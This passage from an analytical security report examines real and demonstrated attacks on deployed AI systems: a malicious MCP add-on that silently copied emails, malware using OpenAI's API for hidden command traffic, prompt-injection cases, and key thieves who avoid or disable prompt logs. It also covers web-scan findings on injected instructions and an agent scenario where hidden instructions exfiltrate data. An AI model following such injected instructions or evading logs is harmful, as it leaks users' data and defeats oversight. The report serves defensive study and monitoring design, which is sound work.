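These figures are guesses, as Koi acknowledges, and the dates cast doubt on some of its other claims. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) says that the developer uploaded the add-on on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. The add-on therefore had about two days to gain users' trust before the malicious version appeared, which fits badly with Koi's claim that it had become part of developers' daily routine. Koi published its findings eight days later, on 25 September, according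 to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. The Hacker News (2025) gives a total of 1,643 downloads, but some of these were presumably of the earlier, harmless versions, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the add-on to send real mail.

Somebody had published working spyware for AI assistants, but the number of victims is unknown. Koi reported it eight days after the malicious release. The developer deleted the add-on from npm after Koi got in touch, but where it was already installed, it would keep copying emails to the outside address until people uninstalled it or the address stopped accepting mail.

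This case shows a limit of AI-specific monitoring. If an assistant asked the add-on to email an invoice to a customer, the tool-call log kept by the assistant's application would record a request with the customer as the only recipient, then a message saying that the email was sent. Both entries would be accurate, but they would omit the other recipient, which the add-on inserted after receiving the request. The model and the application had no information about that recipient, so an investigator who trusted the log would conclude that nothing was wrong.

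Records of outgoing mail would have shown the extra recipient. Koi claims that no traditional security tool would have flagged the add-on, but it advises affected users to search their email logs for the outside address. A company would also have needed an inventory of its assistants' add-ons and their versions to work out whether it was affected. Koi says that such add-ons don't appear in companies' inventories. That is probably too sweeping, but it is easy to believe of a tool that a programmer installed in a minute.

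### SesameOp: spies with an OpenAI account

An organisation's approved AI traffic can also hide malware that doesn't target AI. In July 2025, Microsoft's incident responders investigated a break-in at an unnamed organisation, where intruders had been present for several months, apparently to spy. Microsoft (2025) reported that November that one of the intruders' programs, which it calls SesameOp, communicated with them through OpenAI.

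Malware on a company's computers needs a way to receive commands and send back results. If it contacts a server that the attackers own, defenders may recognise the address and block it. The SesameOp malware instead used the Assistants API, an interface that OpenAI offered to developers for building custom assistants. It used the API's message storage without running a model. The attackers left encrypted commands there, and the malware collected them, ran them on the infected computer and left the results in the same place.

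From the outside, this looked like a program using a well-known AI service. The connection was encrypted and went to a legitimate destination, so a firewall log would give little cause for concern at a company whose developers use OpenAI every day. The connection might have stood out at a company that didn't use OpenAI, if somebody was looking. A good inventory of AI use would help, since the infected computers wouldn't be on it.

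The victim's own prompt logs would not have helped, because the malware carried its own key to an OpenAI account and sent no messages through the victim's AI systems. Microsoft and OpenAI believe the attackers used that account. OpenAI had access to the account's activity and disabled the account after Microsoft shared its findings. Microsoft does not report that OpenAI had noticed anything before then. OpenAI also had no flaw to fix, because the attackers had used the interface's normal features.

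Microsoft recommends keeping a record that links each connection to the program that made it. Its suggested search counts, for every program, how many computers contacted OpenAI and on how many days. A server utility that contacts OpenAI every day from two machines deserves a closer look. Even this might not be conclusive, because the intruders had hidden their malicious code inside Microsoft's own tools for programmers. At a company that writes software with AI, someone who saw such a tool contacting OpenAI could easily assume that a developer had set it up.

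It isn't clear how long SesameOp itself was running, because "several months" refers to the intruders' whole stay. Microsoft also doesn't say what first revealed the intrusion. Its researchers found SesameOp while searching for more of the altered programming tools, so they seem to have discovered the malware before its connection to OpenAI.

### Time to discovery

No attacks using EchoLeak or ShadowLeak are known, so for these the table gives the time from the researchers' report to the supplier's fix, not the time taken to discover an attack.

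| Case | Status | Time to discovery | Missing record |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Researchers' demonstration, no known victims | No known attack; fixed about four months after the report | Text of Copilot's answers, matched to the emails and files it read |
| ShadowLeak | Researchers' demonstration, no known victims | No known attack; fixed about seven weeks after the report | The agent's log of the web addresses it opened, on OpenAI's side |
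| Salesloft Drift | Real attack; over 700 organisations potentially affected, 22 confirmed by September 2025 | 11 days at Cloudflare, six of them after the main theft | Salesforce's log of the Drift account, which existed but prompted no action in time |
| Nx | Real attack; over 1,700 users had secrets published | Four to five hours until removal of the packages; longer for most of the organisations Wiz contacted | Record on each computer of what started the AI assistant |
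| postmark-mcp | Real malicious add-on; number of victims unknown | At most eight days | Outgoing mail log with all recipients, and an inventory of add-ons |
| SesameOp | Real spying operation against an unnamed organisation | Up to several months | Network log that names the program behind each connection to OpenAI |

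## How common is this exploitation in practice?

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of how often attackers exploit deployed AI systems, and a handful of well-documented cases can't provide one. In IBM's yearly study of data breaches, 21% of organisations reported a security incident involving their AI models or applications. This widely quoted figure covers only organisations that had already suffered a data breach, and only the incidents they had noticed. Companies that investigate break-ins and researchers who scan the web have evidence that doesn't depend on survey answers, but they haven't used it to calculate a rate of attacks.

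### IBM's study of 602 breached organisations

IBM (2026) released the latest edition of its *Cost of a Data Breach Report* on 29 July 2026. The research company Ponemon Institute carried out the study, and IBM sponsored it and analysed the results. It covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. According to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), they came from 17 industries in 16 countries and regions, and the researchers conducted 3,558 interviews, or about six per organisation. This should give a fuller picture than surveying one person at each.

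The researchers selected organisations by judgement rather than at random, so a margin of error can't be calculated. They believe their selection favours organisations with mature privacy and security programmes, and they didn't test whether those that declined to take part were different. All the answers about AI are the organisations' own accounts of their failures. IBM also sells the kinds of identity, encryption and automation products that the study presents favourably. Emerging Europe found a few inconsistencies in the report. The rise in average US breach costs, for example, is given as 13% on one page and 11% on another.

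The main figures on AI are these:

| What the organisations reported | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| A security incident involving their own AI models or applications | 13% | 21% |
| A security incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
| An AI governance policy in place | 37% | 32% |
| Regular audits for unsanctioned AI | 34% | 29% |

The 21% comes to about 126 organisations. The two most common types of incident, at 27% each, were cloud misconfigurations that affected AI systems and compromises of connected applications, plug-ins or APIs (the interfaces programs use to communicate). If these are shares of the 126, each type occurred at about 34 organisations. The Drift theft would count as a compromise of a connected application, since the thieves used such an application's tokens. A model server left open to the internet might count as a cloud misconfiguration.

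Prompt injection must have been no more common than these two types, so at most about 34 of the 602 organisations, or less than 6%, reported it. IBM puts the average cost of a breach involving prompt injection at $5.89 million, the second highest of any type of AI incident. With so few cases, one or two very expensive breaches could have raised this average considerably.

Shadow AI incidents were about twice as common as incidents involving the organisation's own AI. If both figures are shares of the whole sample, at least 22% of organisations had a shadow AI incident but no incident involving their own models or applications. About half of the shadow AI incidents (49%) led to lost or compromised data. As in Check Point's survey, a shadow AI incident doesn't require an attacker, so the 43% figure is a poor measure of exploitation. It is good evidence, though, that many organisations were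 using AI they weren't monitoring.

The 29% audit figure may overstate how many organisations regularly looked for unsanctioned AI. IBM's press release on the previous edition (2025) gave the equivalent figure, 34%, as a share of organisations that had AI governance policies, not of the whole sample. If the 2026 figure has the same base, only about 9% of the breached organisations (29% of the 32% with policies), or about 56, ran these audits. Emerging Europe treats the 29% as a share of all 602, which would be about 175 organisations. In either case, such an audit only helps with the inventory of AI systems.

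The same study reports that one in four organisations with a malicious breach said the attack was AI-driven, up 56% from the year before. This figure covers attackers who used AI as a tool, so it is separate from the 21%. Deepfakes and other impersonation made up 45% of these attacks.

### From breached organisations to all organisations

IBM's own headlines encourage readers to apply these percentages to organisations in general. In its 2026 press release, IBM wrote "More than 20% of organizations reported a breach targeting AI models or applications", and explained only in the closing paragraph that every organisation in the study had been breached. After the 2025 edition, Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline* reported that 13% of organisations were already facing such breaches.

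Converting the 21% to a share of all organisations requires multiplying it by the share of similar organisations that suffer a data breach in a year, which IBM doesn't measure. If that share were 10%, about 2% of all organisations would have had both a data breach and an AI incident. If it were 30%, about 6% would have. These percentages are only illustrative, but the real share could be far from one in five.

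The calculation leaves out organisations whose AI was attacked without a data breach. For instance, a company that lost money but no data to LLMjacking might not have qualified for the study. The true share could therefore be higher. The surveys by Check Point and DigiCert weren't limited to breached organisations, but they include too many other kinds of incident to show whether it is.

The rise from 13% to 21% is also hard to interpret, partly because IBM studies different organisations each year. Attackers may have become more active, but organisations may also have had more AI to attack, or become more likely to recognise an AI incident. In the 2025 edition, another 8% said they didn't know whether their AI had been compromised. If all of them had been, which is unlikely, the 2025 figure would also have been 21%.

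### Testing the 92% figure

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of organisations that had an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. The obvious inference is that missing controls caused the breaches. IBM's researchers encourage this inference in a passage quoted by Cybersecurity Dive (2026), saying that identity controls have failed to keep pace with AI and that "The outcome is predictable".

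A figure about victims alone can't support that inference, because the controls may have been just as rare among organisations whose AI wasn't attacked. IBM also reports that only 40% of the whole sample applied access controls to AI models and data. The useful comparison is therefore between the 92% of victims and the roughly 60% of the whole sample that lacked these controls, which is a much smaller gap than the headline suggests.

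The difference would still be large if both figures measured the same thing. The table shows what each would imply for the 602 organisations, rounded to whole numbers.

| | AI incident | No AI incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls on AI | 10 | 231 | 241 |
| No access controls on AI | 116 | 245 | 361 |
| Total | 126 | 476 | 602 |

On these numbers, about 32% of the organisations without controls had an AI incident (116 of 361), compared with about 4% of those with controls (10 of 241). This nearly eightfold difference would be worth taking seriously even in an imperfect sample.

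But the two questions probably don't match. According to Emerging Europe, the 92% lacked proper controls, which include role-based access (permissions that depend on a person's job) and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity when signing in). The 40% had access controls of any kind. A company that protected its chatbot with only a shared password might count as having controls under the second question but not the first.

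If 85% of the whole sample lacked *proper* controls, that would be about 512 organisations, of which 116 (23%) would have had an AI incident. Of the other 90 organisations, 10 (11%) would have had one. The eightfold difference would shrink to a twofold one. If 92% of the whole sample lacked proper controls, there would be no difference.

IBM's wording was already loose in 2025, when the figure was 97%. The headline of that year's press release said these organisations lacked "proper" controls, while the text made the stronger claim that they had no AI access controls. The release also gave no figure for the whole sample to compare with the 97%.

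Hindsight may also have affected the answers. An organisation whose AI has been broken into is more likely to judge its controls inadequate than one with identical controls that nobody has tested. Counting organisations that had no AI could cause an error in the other direction. They had nothing to control and couldn't have had an incident involving their own AI, so if the 60% includes them, the share of AI users without controls was lower and the gap between victims and other users was wider than it appears.

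Even if the questions matched perfectly, the study wouldn't establish the cause. Organisations that restrict access to their AI probably do other things well, such as fixing software flaws quickly, and the study can't separate these effects.

The 92% figure isn't evidence about monitoring, because a company can control access strictly and still keep no prompt log. IBM didn't publish how many of the 126 organisations kept prompt or tool-call logs, or how many first learned of an incident from those logs. Those numbers would have been more useful for judging whether attackers benefit from missing monitoring.

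### How poor detection distorts the count

Any count based on victims' answers misses undetected attacks, because an organisation can report only the attacks it knows about. Suppose two groups of 1,000 firms each suffer 100 attacks on their AI systems in a year, and each attack hits a different firm. Firms in the first group keep good records and review them, so they detect 80 attacks. Firms in the second group don't, and they detect 20. In a survey, 8% of the first group and 2% of the second would report an attack. The firms with weaker monitoring would look four times safer, although 10% of each group was attacked.

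The survey would find 100 attacks among the 2,000 firms, half of the true number. If the second group then adopted the first group's monitoring and attackers carried on as before, the second group would detect 80 attacks instead of 20, and the total would rise from 100 to 160. A journalist could truthfully report a 60% rise in known attacks in a year when the actual number hadn't changed.

That happens to be almost the same as the 61% rise in IBM's figure (from 13% to 21%). IBM's other answers give little sign that detection improved, since the share of organisations running audits for unsanctioned AI fell. Growing use of AI is probably a simpler explanation. Still, the example shows that better detection alone could produce a rise this large, and IBM's data can't rule that out.

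Poor detection can also hide a real difference in risk. If the unmonitored firms suffered 200 attacks instead of 100 and still detected one in five, they would report 40 and look half as exposed as the first group, despite suffering twice as many attacks.

IBM's study has this problem at two stages. An organisation must discover a data breach to be in the sample, and must then discover that its AI was involved to be counted in the 21%. Companies with the poorest monitoring are likely to be missed at each stage.

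Digitalisation World's *A third of European organisations don't know if they've been hit* reports that 35% of the European organisations polled couldn't say whether they had suffered an AI-powered cyberattack. The figure comes from the latest AI poll by ISACA, a professional association for people who work in IT audit, governance and security. Like IBM's one-in-four figure, it is about attackers who use AI, so it doesn't mean that 35% can't tell whether their own assistant was attacked.

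The 35% also doesn't directly measure missing logs. Even with complete records, a company may be unable to tell whether a person or a language model wrote a phishing email. And ISACA polled individual professionals, some of whom may not have known what their security team knew. IBM's respondents were more certain. Only 8% in 2025 didn't know whether their AI had been compromised, and in 2026 only 11% of those with a malicious breach couldn't determine whether the attacker had used AI. But IBM's organisations had all discovered a breach, so they had a reason to investigate.

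Better evidence on detection comes from investigators, though it covers break-ins of every kind. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that in 52% of its investigations in 2025, the organisation itself found the first evidence of the attack. In the other 48%, the organisation learned of the attack from an outside party, such as the police or a security company (34%), or from the attackers (14%).

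Attackers told the victim much more often in ransomware cases, 44% of the time, because they can't collect a ransom without making contact. A thief who runs a chat service on a stolen cloud key has a strong incentive to stay quiet. Counts of known incidents therefore probably under-represent LLMjacking and quiet data theft compared with ransomware.

Slow discovery also makes recent figures incomplete. In Mandiant's cases, attackers spent a median of 14 days inside a victim's systems before discovery, but the median for espionage cases was 122 days. Some AI incidents from the last months of IBM's study period may have been discovered only after the interviews.

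### What incident responders report

Incident responders examine a victim's systems directly, so they may find attacks that a survey of victims would miss. Mandiant spent more than 500,000 hours on such investigations in 2025. In *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the company says it doesn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures.

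This is a useful check on more alarming claims, but the context suggests that Mandiant mainly meant attackers' use of AI. It describes cases of attacks on victims' own AI but doesn't say what share of its investigations involved them. Its investigators found attackers stealing credentials for AI applications and targeting companies that develop AI. They also investigated an attack through npm packages that closely resembles the Nx case.

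The usual categories for how attackers got in don't show how common this exploitation is either. Where Mandiant could identify the entry point, it was a known software flaw in 32% of cases, voice phishing in 11%, stolen credentials in 9% and a compromised third party in 5%. None of these categories is specific to AI, so an intruder who ran models with a leaked cloud key would probably be counted under stolen credentials, and the Drift customers under third-party compromise.

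One of the groups that Mandiant encountered most often in the Americas had stolen tokens from a software supplier and used them to get into the systems of the supplier's clients. Mandiant's description fits the Drift theft but doesn't mention AI. A count of AI incidents can therefore miss an attack on an AI product, even one that is among an investigator's most common cases.

Mandiant's clients aren't typical victims, because they knew something was wrong and thought it serious enough to hire outside investigators. A company that discovered a few thousand dollars of unexplained model use would probably cancel the key and dispute the bill with its cloud provider.

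Verizon's yearly *Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR) has a much larger collection of cases. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026). Almost a hundred organisations contributed the cases, and Verizon warns in its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) that the details of an incident are often missing. If a contributor records only that someone used a stolen password, nobody can later tell whether the password opened an AI system.

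In jcmunera's summary, the report's material on AI covers two other subjects, the first of which is attackers' use of AI. Verizon and Anthropic analysed 793 malicious users of Claude whom Anthropic had acted against for breaking its rules. The typical user asked for help with about 15 known attack techniques. The analysis doesn't show how many of these users' targets had AI systems or whether anyone attacked those systems.

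Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) is misleading about shadow AI. It says that employees' use of unapproved shadow AI tripled to 45%. But in the passage of Verizon's report included in Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), 45% is the share of employees who regularly use AI on company devices, "authorized or not". Of these users, 67% did so through accounts that didn't belong to the company, which comes to about 30% of all employees.

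Verizon also found that shadow AI had become the third most common non-malicious action by insiders in its data on leaks, with its share four times that of the year before. Employees most often submitted source code. The data comes from leak-detection software rather than surveys and shows substantial unmonitored AI use, but it doesn't count attacks.

Public databases collect individual cases but don't show how common exploitation is. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, contains case studies of both real attacks and researchers' demonstrations, so counting its entries doesn't give the number of victims. The AI Incident Database collects published reports of harm involving AI, and many of those incidents involve no attacker. Both databases include an incident only if someone notices it and makes it public, and most companies that find unexplained charges for model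 use have no reason to announce them.

Security testers know more about how easy the attacks are than about how often they happen. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes tests the company ran on clients' AI applications in 2025. In one, the testers hid instructions in a single-pixel image, and the model followed them. In another, they used a flaw in access permissions to plant an instruction in a user's profile, and the client's AI agent emailed private data to the testers every time that user logged in.

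Mandiant's consultants also found that their clients generally had no register of their AI applications, and that security teams often didn't know which behaviour to monitor. These clients had paid for an assessment, so they may have been more concerned about security than most companies or had more complicated systems. The tests show that skilled people could exploit weaknesses in these systems, but not whether criminals had tried.

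### Injected instructions on the web

When attackers put indirect prompt injections on public web pages, anyone can look for them. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for such pages in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month.

Google first searched for typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI". It then used its Gemini model to assess what the suspicious text was for and whether it belonged with the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results. The later stages were necessary because most pages that contained such phrases were harmless, including research papers and articles about prompt injection. A company that searched its own prompt logs for the same phrases would probably also get many false alarms, particularly if its staff read about security.

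Most of the genuine injections weren't attempts to steal anything. Some were pranks that told an AI to change its tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries of their pages to include certain information, or wanted assistants to recommend their business over its competitors. Others tried to keep AI systems away, and one page led them to another that generated endless text, apparently to waste their resources.

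Google found a small number of injections that aimed to steal data, and several that told an AI to destroy files on its user's machine. Most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google thought the destructive example it examined was unlikely to work. It didn't find significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. This is some of the best evidence that large-scale attacks through web pages were still uncommon in early 2026, because it doesn't depend on victims noticing the attacks.

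The scan relied on Common Crawl, which leaves out most social media and pages that require a login, and its search for known phrases can miss instructions in unusual wording. It also did not cover email, which researchers used to deliver the instructions in EchoLeak and ShadowLeak. A targeted attacker would have good reason to prefer email, since a message goes to a chosen victim and never appears in a public archive.

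Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the number of pages, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of each month's archive. If the archive grew from two to three billion pages, it would contain about 50% more injections even if they were no more common. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication as AI agents become more capable and therefore more valuable to attack. This forecast is plausible, but the 32% increase is weak evidence for it.

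Other companies' findings are broadly similar. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for injected instructions in data it collects from the web. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* says that the team confirmed active abuse on live websites in March 2026 and documented 22 techniques. The number of techniques doesn't show how common the attacks are, because one person could use all 22. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against these attacks, so it has more reason than most to emphasise that they are real.

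The security company Forcepoint also searched for injections on websites. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several websites, which it took as a sign of organised tools rather than isolated experiments. The two findings are compatible because site owners can share a tool to promote their businesses without wanting to steal data.

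All three companies counted malicious pages, not successful attacks. A malicious page does harm only if an AI system reads it, follows its instructions and has enough access to carry them out. The web scans don't measure any of these conditions. GreyNoise's and Pillar's honeypot counts have a similar limit. Records of successful attacks would have to come from the organisations that run the AI systems or from their suppliers.

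## Does missing monitoring attract attacks, or only let them go unnoticed?

Missing monitoring could help attackers in four ways, and each would leave different evidence:

- Attackers might choose a target because nobody is watching it. If so, they would attack unmonitored systems more often than similar monitored ones, or check for monitoring and leave when they found it.
- An attack might succeed because nobody steps in. To show this, an investigator needs a warning sign that appeared before the damage, and somebody who could have acted on it in time.
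- An attack might last longer. The evidence would be the time from first misuse to last, compared between organisations that review their records and organisations that don't.
- The victim might be unable to establish the extent of the attack. An investigation would then end with questions that a missing record could have answered.

Missing monitoring attracts attacks only if it affects which targets attackers choose. Otherwise, the attacks would have begun anyway. If a company's logs deter attackers, they are useful even if nobody reads them, but somebody has to read them in time to stop or shorten an attack.

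### Do attackers look for unwatched accounts?

The best evidence that missing monitoring attracts some attacks comes from LLMjacking. According to Permiso, the reverse proxy that thieves most often used would not, by default, run models with a stolen AWS key if the account's prompt logging was on. Brucato notes that the software's stated reason was "privacy". Sysdig also saw intruders check the logging setting and leave a key unused if logging was on. Brucato and Clark report that in the November 2025 break-in, the intruder checked the same setting, found logging off and then started calling models.

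But a thief can look up the setting only after using a key to get into the account. The missing log can't have led the thief there, though it may have influenced what the thief did next.

The thieves also don't seem to be avoiding detection in general, because a thief who avoids only the prompt log still appears in AWS's audit log. A seller who avoids only the prompt log is probably trying to hide what customers write.

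A seller with many stolen keys can also switch to one that isn't logged. Turning on the prompt log may therefore protect one company by shifting the theft to another, without reducing the total. If most companies turned it on, sellers would have more reason to accept logged keys or to interfere with the logs. By September 2024, Sysdig had seen intruders switch the prompt log off.

Prompt logging doesn't deter every thief. Permiso's honeypot had it on and still saw heavy use. At least one intruder had checked the logging setting in the weeks before the heavy use, and logging may have deterred some intruders. Permiso had no second account with logging off for comparison, so there is no way to tell.

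Outside AI, Mandiant reports that some spying groups deliberately target devices such as routers and virtual private network (VPN) equipment, which usually lack detection software. This is a clearer case of attackers choosing a target partly because it is unmonitored, although these devices also let spies intercept passwords that pass through them.

### The known cases, sorted by effect

For each real attack, the table lists the best-supported effect of missing monitoring and what the attacker had that would have been enough to start even if monitoring had no gaps.

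| Case | Effect with the best support | Reason | What was enough to begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMjacking of Permiso's clients | Unknown extent | Without prompt logs, nobody could find out what the thieves used the models for | Keys, mostly published by mistake |
| AWS break-in, November 2025 | Unknown extent | The purpose of the 13 model calls is still unclear | A key in public storage, then excessive permissions |
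| Storm-2139 | Longer duration, but weakly | Microsoft mentions no customer that noticed before it did | Stolen keys |
| Salesloft Drift, at Cloudflare | Nobody stepped in | The intruder signed in four and a half days before the main theft, and Salesforce's log recorded it | A stolen token with broad permissions |
| Nx | Longer duration | Most leaked tokens still worked a day after GitHub took down the pages that exposed them | A stolen publishing token |
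| postmark-mcp | Longer duration | The add-on copied emails for up to eight days before Koi reported it | An add-on that users installed themselves |
| SesameOp | Longer duration | The intruders stayed for months, and their commands looked like normal AI traffic | An existing foothold in the network |

The table leaves out EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, which have no known victims. In both, an unrepaired flaw was enough to leak data.

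None of these cases is evidence that an attacker picked an organisation because it didn't monitor its AI. In every case where we know how the attacker got in, the attack could have started just as easily against a company with perfect logs. The lack of monitoring mattered after the attacker got in, and how much depended on how fast the attacker moved.

An attacker used a stolen token to get into Cloudflare's Salesforce account, but the company had days in which it could have canceled the token and prevented the data theft. The November 2025 intruder was gone within two hours, so only a very fast response would have helped. In the Nx attack, faster discovery could not have stopped the first theft, but it could have prevented attackers from using the stolen tokens days later.

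The prompt log would probably have shown the extent of the two intrusions where it is unknown, if the intruders had left logging on. An administrator can usually turn logging off, and the November intruder had administrator rights. Mandiant describes a similar problem in ordinary intrusions, where companies may delete old logs before they discover the attack. One type of malware stayed on network devices for nearly 400 days, while many companies keep logs for 90. A company that discovered such an intrusion on day 400 would have no logs from the first 310 days, including those that could show how the attackers got in.

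The table also can't include attacks that nobody discovered, and those are the cases in which missing monitoring would have mattered most.

### Basic controls or AI-specific monitoring?

The argument for spending on basic controls first is that most AI incidents begin with ordinary failures. Mandiant's assessment of intrusions in 2025, written by its head of consulting, Jurgen Kutscher, supports this. Limor Kessem of IBM makes the same argument about attacks on AI itself. IBM's study found similar incident rates whether organisations used open-source models or a supplier's, and she concludes that the problem is mainly how organisations manage and secure AI systems once they are in use.

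The researchers who investigated LLMjacking give similar advice. Brucato lists three ways the 2024 attack could have been prevented: repairing known flaws, storing credentials safely and limiting each account's permissions. Brucato and Clark make seven recommendations after the November 2025 break-in. Five concern permissions, configuration or control over program code, and the sixth is to turn on the prompt log.

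Basic controls, such as keeping AWS keys out of public code or making them expire after an hour, also protect against more than one kind of attack. With them in place, a thief can do little with models or anything else in the account, while a prompt log records only what the thief does with models.

Willison (2026), a software developer, agrees with the security researcher Johann Rehberger that the only safe option where an attack is possible is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an AI agent can reach. Their precautions also include monitoring, limiting network access and keeping credentials away from the agent. In the case they discuss, Claude detected running malware, but an automatic safety check blocked its attempt to stop the program. Detecting the malware was therefore little use, whereas a sandbox could have limited the damage.

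Basic controls can't stop an account or an assistant from misusing access it is supposed to have. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies give the example of an agent that approves purchases and deals with suppliers. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. Every action appears in the audit log under a trusted name, so the log looks legitimate, which delays discovery. The agencies therefore advise organisations to monitor what agents do, including their tool calls and decisions, and to look for departures from normal behaviour.

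This example is hypothetical, and it also begins with an ordinary failure, because the company gave the agent too much access. But a sales assistant, unlike the accounts clerk's assistant, has to write to outside addresses to do its job. If hidden instructions make it send a confidential price list to a stranger who looks like a customer, it has used only permissions it needs. The company could require a person to approve every message, or monitor the assistant's behaviour for signs that something is wrong.

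Fixing the model may not be possible either. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types database commands into a website form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate, which language models can't reliably do. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

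He still puts design before monitoring. His main advice is to use ordinary software, rather than another model, to restrict what an assistant can do. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. After that, he recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the full input and output as well as tool calls. Attackers usually need several attempts, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. Watching for these failures could stop an attack on a company's own custom assistant, but it would work less well for a widely sold product, because attackers could practise on their own account first.

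The two sides differ mainly over what to do first. Kutscher also recommends watching for unusual bulk requests and suspicious use of integration tokens, which describes the Drift theft well. ASD's ACSC wants AI security to be part of existing security work rather than a separate discipline. The right order depends on the system. A company with exposed keys or excessive permissions should fix those before it buys a product that analyses prompts. If an assistant needs broad access to be useful, monitoring its behaviour is also a basic control.

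Monitoring also depends on access control. An agent that can delete its own records, or an intruder with permission to switch off logging, can make the monitoring useless. ASD's ACSC advises organisations to run agents in environments where the agents can't write to the logs, and to have a person approve any request to delete logs.

### A trial with decoy accounts

A randomised trial could settle at least part of the question. Researchers would set up identical AWS accounts, each with a working key, turn on the prompt log in a random half, and leak all the keys in the same way. The audit log would be on in every account so that the researchers could count calls to models in both groups. If thieves used the accounts with prompt logs much less, the logs would have put them off. The researchers should keep each account in its original group even if an intruder changes the log setting, because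 switching the prompt log off is one possible response to it.

If thieves heavily used 60% of the accounts without a prompt log and 40% of those with one, the trial would need about 100 accounts in each group to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At $3,500 per account, the size of Permiso's bill, 200 accounts could cost $700,000. If the researchers closed each account after $100 of use, about 2,100 calls at Permiso's average price, the bill would be at most $20,000.

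The trial would need more accounts if one seller found many of the keys, because that seller's software would treat them all alike. AWS would also have to cooperate, since its automatic restrictions on leaked keys now cover Bedrock and could end the trial early. The researchers would also need a way to block abusive material, because people used Permiso's account to generate it.

Researchers could use the same accounts to measure how much a quick response saves, by withdrawing some keys within an hour of the first misuse and others after a month. Testing whether logs help establish an attack's extent would need a different method. Testers could stage attacks on a copy of a company's assistant, give investigators different sets of logs, and compare the investigators' conclusions with what happened.

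Nobody seems to have published a trial of this kind for AI accounts. Permiso's honeypot is equivalent to a single account in one of the two groups such a trial would need. But criminologists have run similar trials with ordinary computers. START's *A Surveillance Banner on Compromised Computer Systems Reduces Hackers’ Active Engagement* (2015) describes one with 660 decoy machines at a US university, about half of which showed intruders a notice that the system was under continuous surveillance.

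The notice made no difference to the number of intrusions, which averaged 4.48 per computer with it and 4.44 without. It may have changed what some intruders did. Among those who stayed at least 50 seconds on their first visit, the ones who saw the notice were 8% less likely to type any commands. On computers where the first intruder had typed nothing, intruders typed commands in 38% of second visits with the notice and 47% without. These results are weaker than they look because the notice could have influenced who stayed for 50 seconds or typed nothing the first time, so the groups being compared may have differed in other ways.

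CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's collection of reviews of crime prevention programmes, rates warning banners "Ineffective", although it found a small effect on how long intruders stayed. That finding comes from *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014), which reports two experiments with 86 and 502 computers. Intrusions were shorter on the computers with a warning, but no less frequent.

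In all of these trials, intruders saw the notice only after they had broken in, just as a thief can check whether prompt logging is on only after getting a key. The trials therefore give some reason to expect that prompt logging would affect what thieves do in an account more than how many target it. Logging could still have a larger effect on model use than a notice would, because a person can ignore a warning, while a proxy set to reject keys with logging on will reject them every time unless its operator changes the setting.

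## Which monitoring would have caught these attacks, and what would it cost?

No single control would have caught all of these attacks. A full prompt log is the most intrusive control, yet it would have contained direct evidence in only three of the six cases from 2025. A spending alarm costs almost nothing but catches only heavy use of stolen models. The table shows what each control could have revealed, assuming someone reads the records or software raises alerts from them.

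| Control | What it could have revealed | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI systems, add-ons and accounts | Model calls from an account with no AI project; which computers had postmark-mcp; SesameOp's contact with OpenAI from machines with no reason for it | Misuse of an approved system, such as Drift | Staff time to keep it current |
| Spending alarm | Heavy LLMjacking, as in Permiso's test | Light use of models, and theft of files | Almost nothing |
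| Prompt log | The attackers' instructions in EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and Nx; what thieves used stolen models for | Drift, postmark-mcp and SesameOp | Review, privacy safeguards and, for busy agents, storage |
| Tool-call log with full details | The web address that the ShadowLeak agent opened | The extra recipient in postmark-mcp; the image request in EchoLeak, which came from the program that displayed the answer | Developers' time and some storage |
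| Separate identity for each agent | Actions that don't fit the agent's job, such as a website chatbot exporting every support case | An attack that stays within the agent's normal work | Developers' time to issue and renew credentials |
| Links between records | Which email led to which action; disagreements between two records of the same event | Anything that neither record contains | Engineering time |

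### The cheap controls

An inventory is most useful when software compares it with what is running. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly checking it against the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't on it. The last step makes the inventory a form of access control, which blocks unknown agents as well as detecting them.

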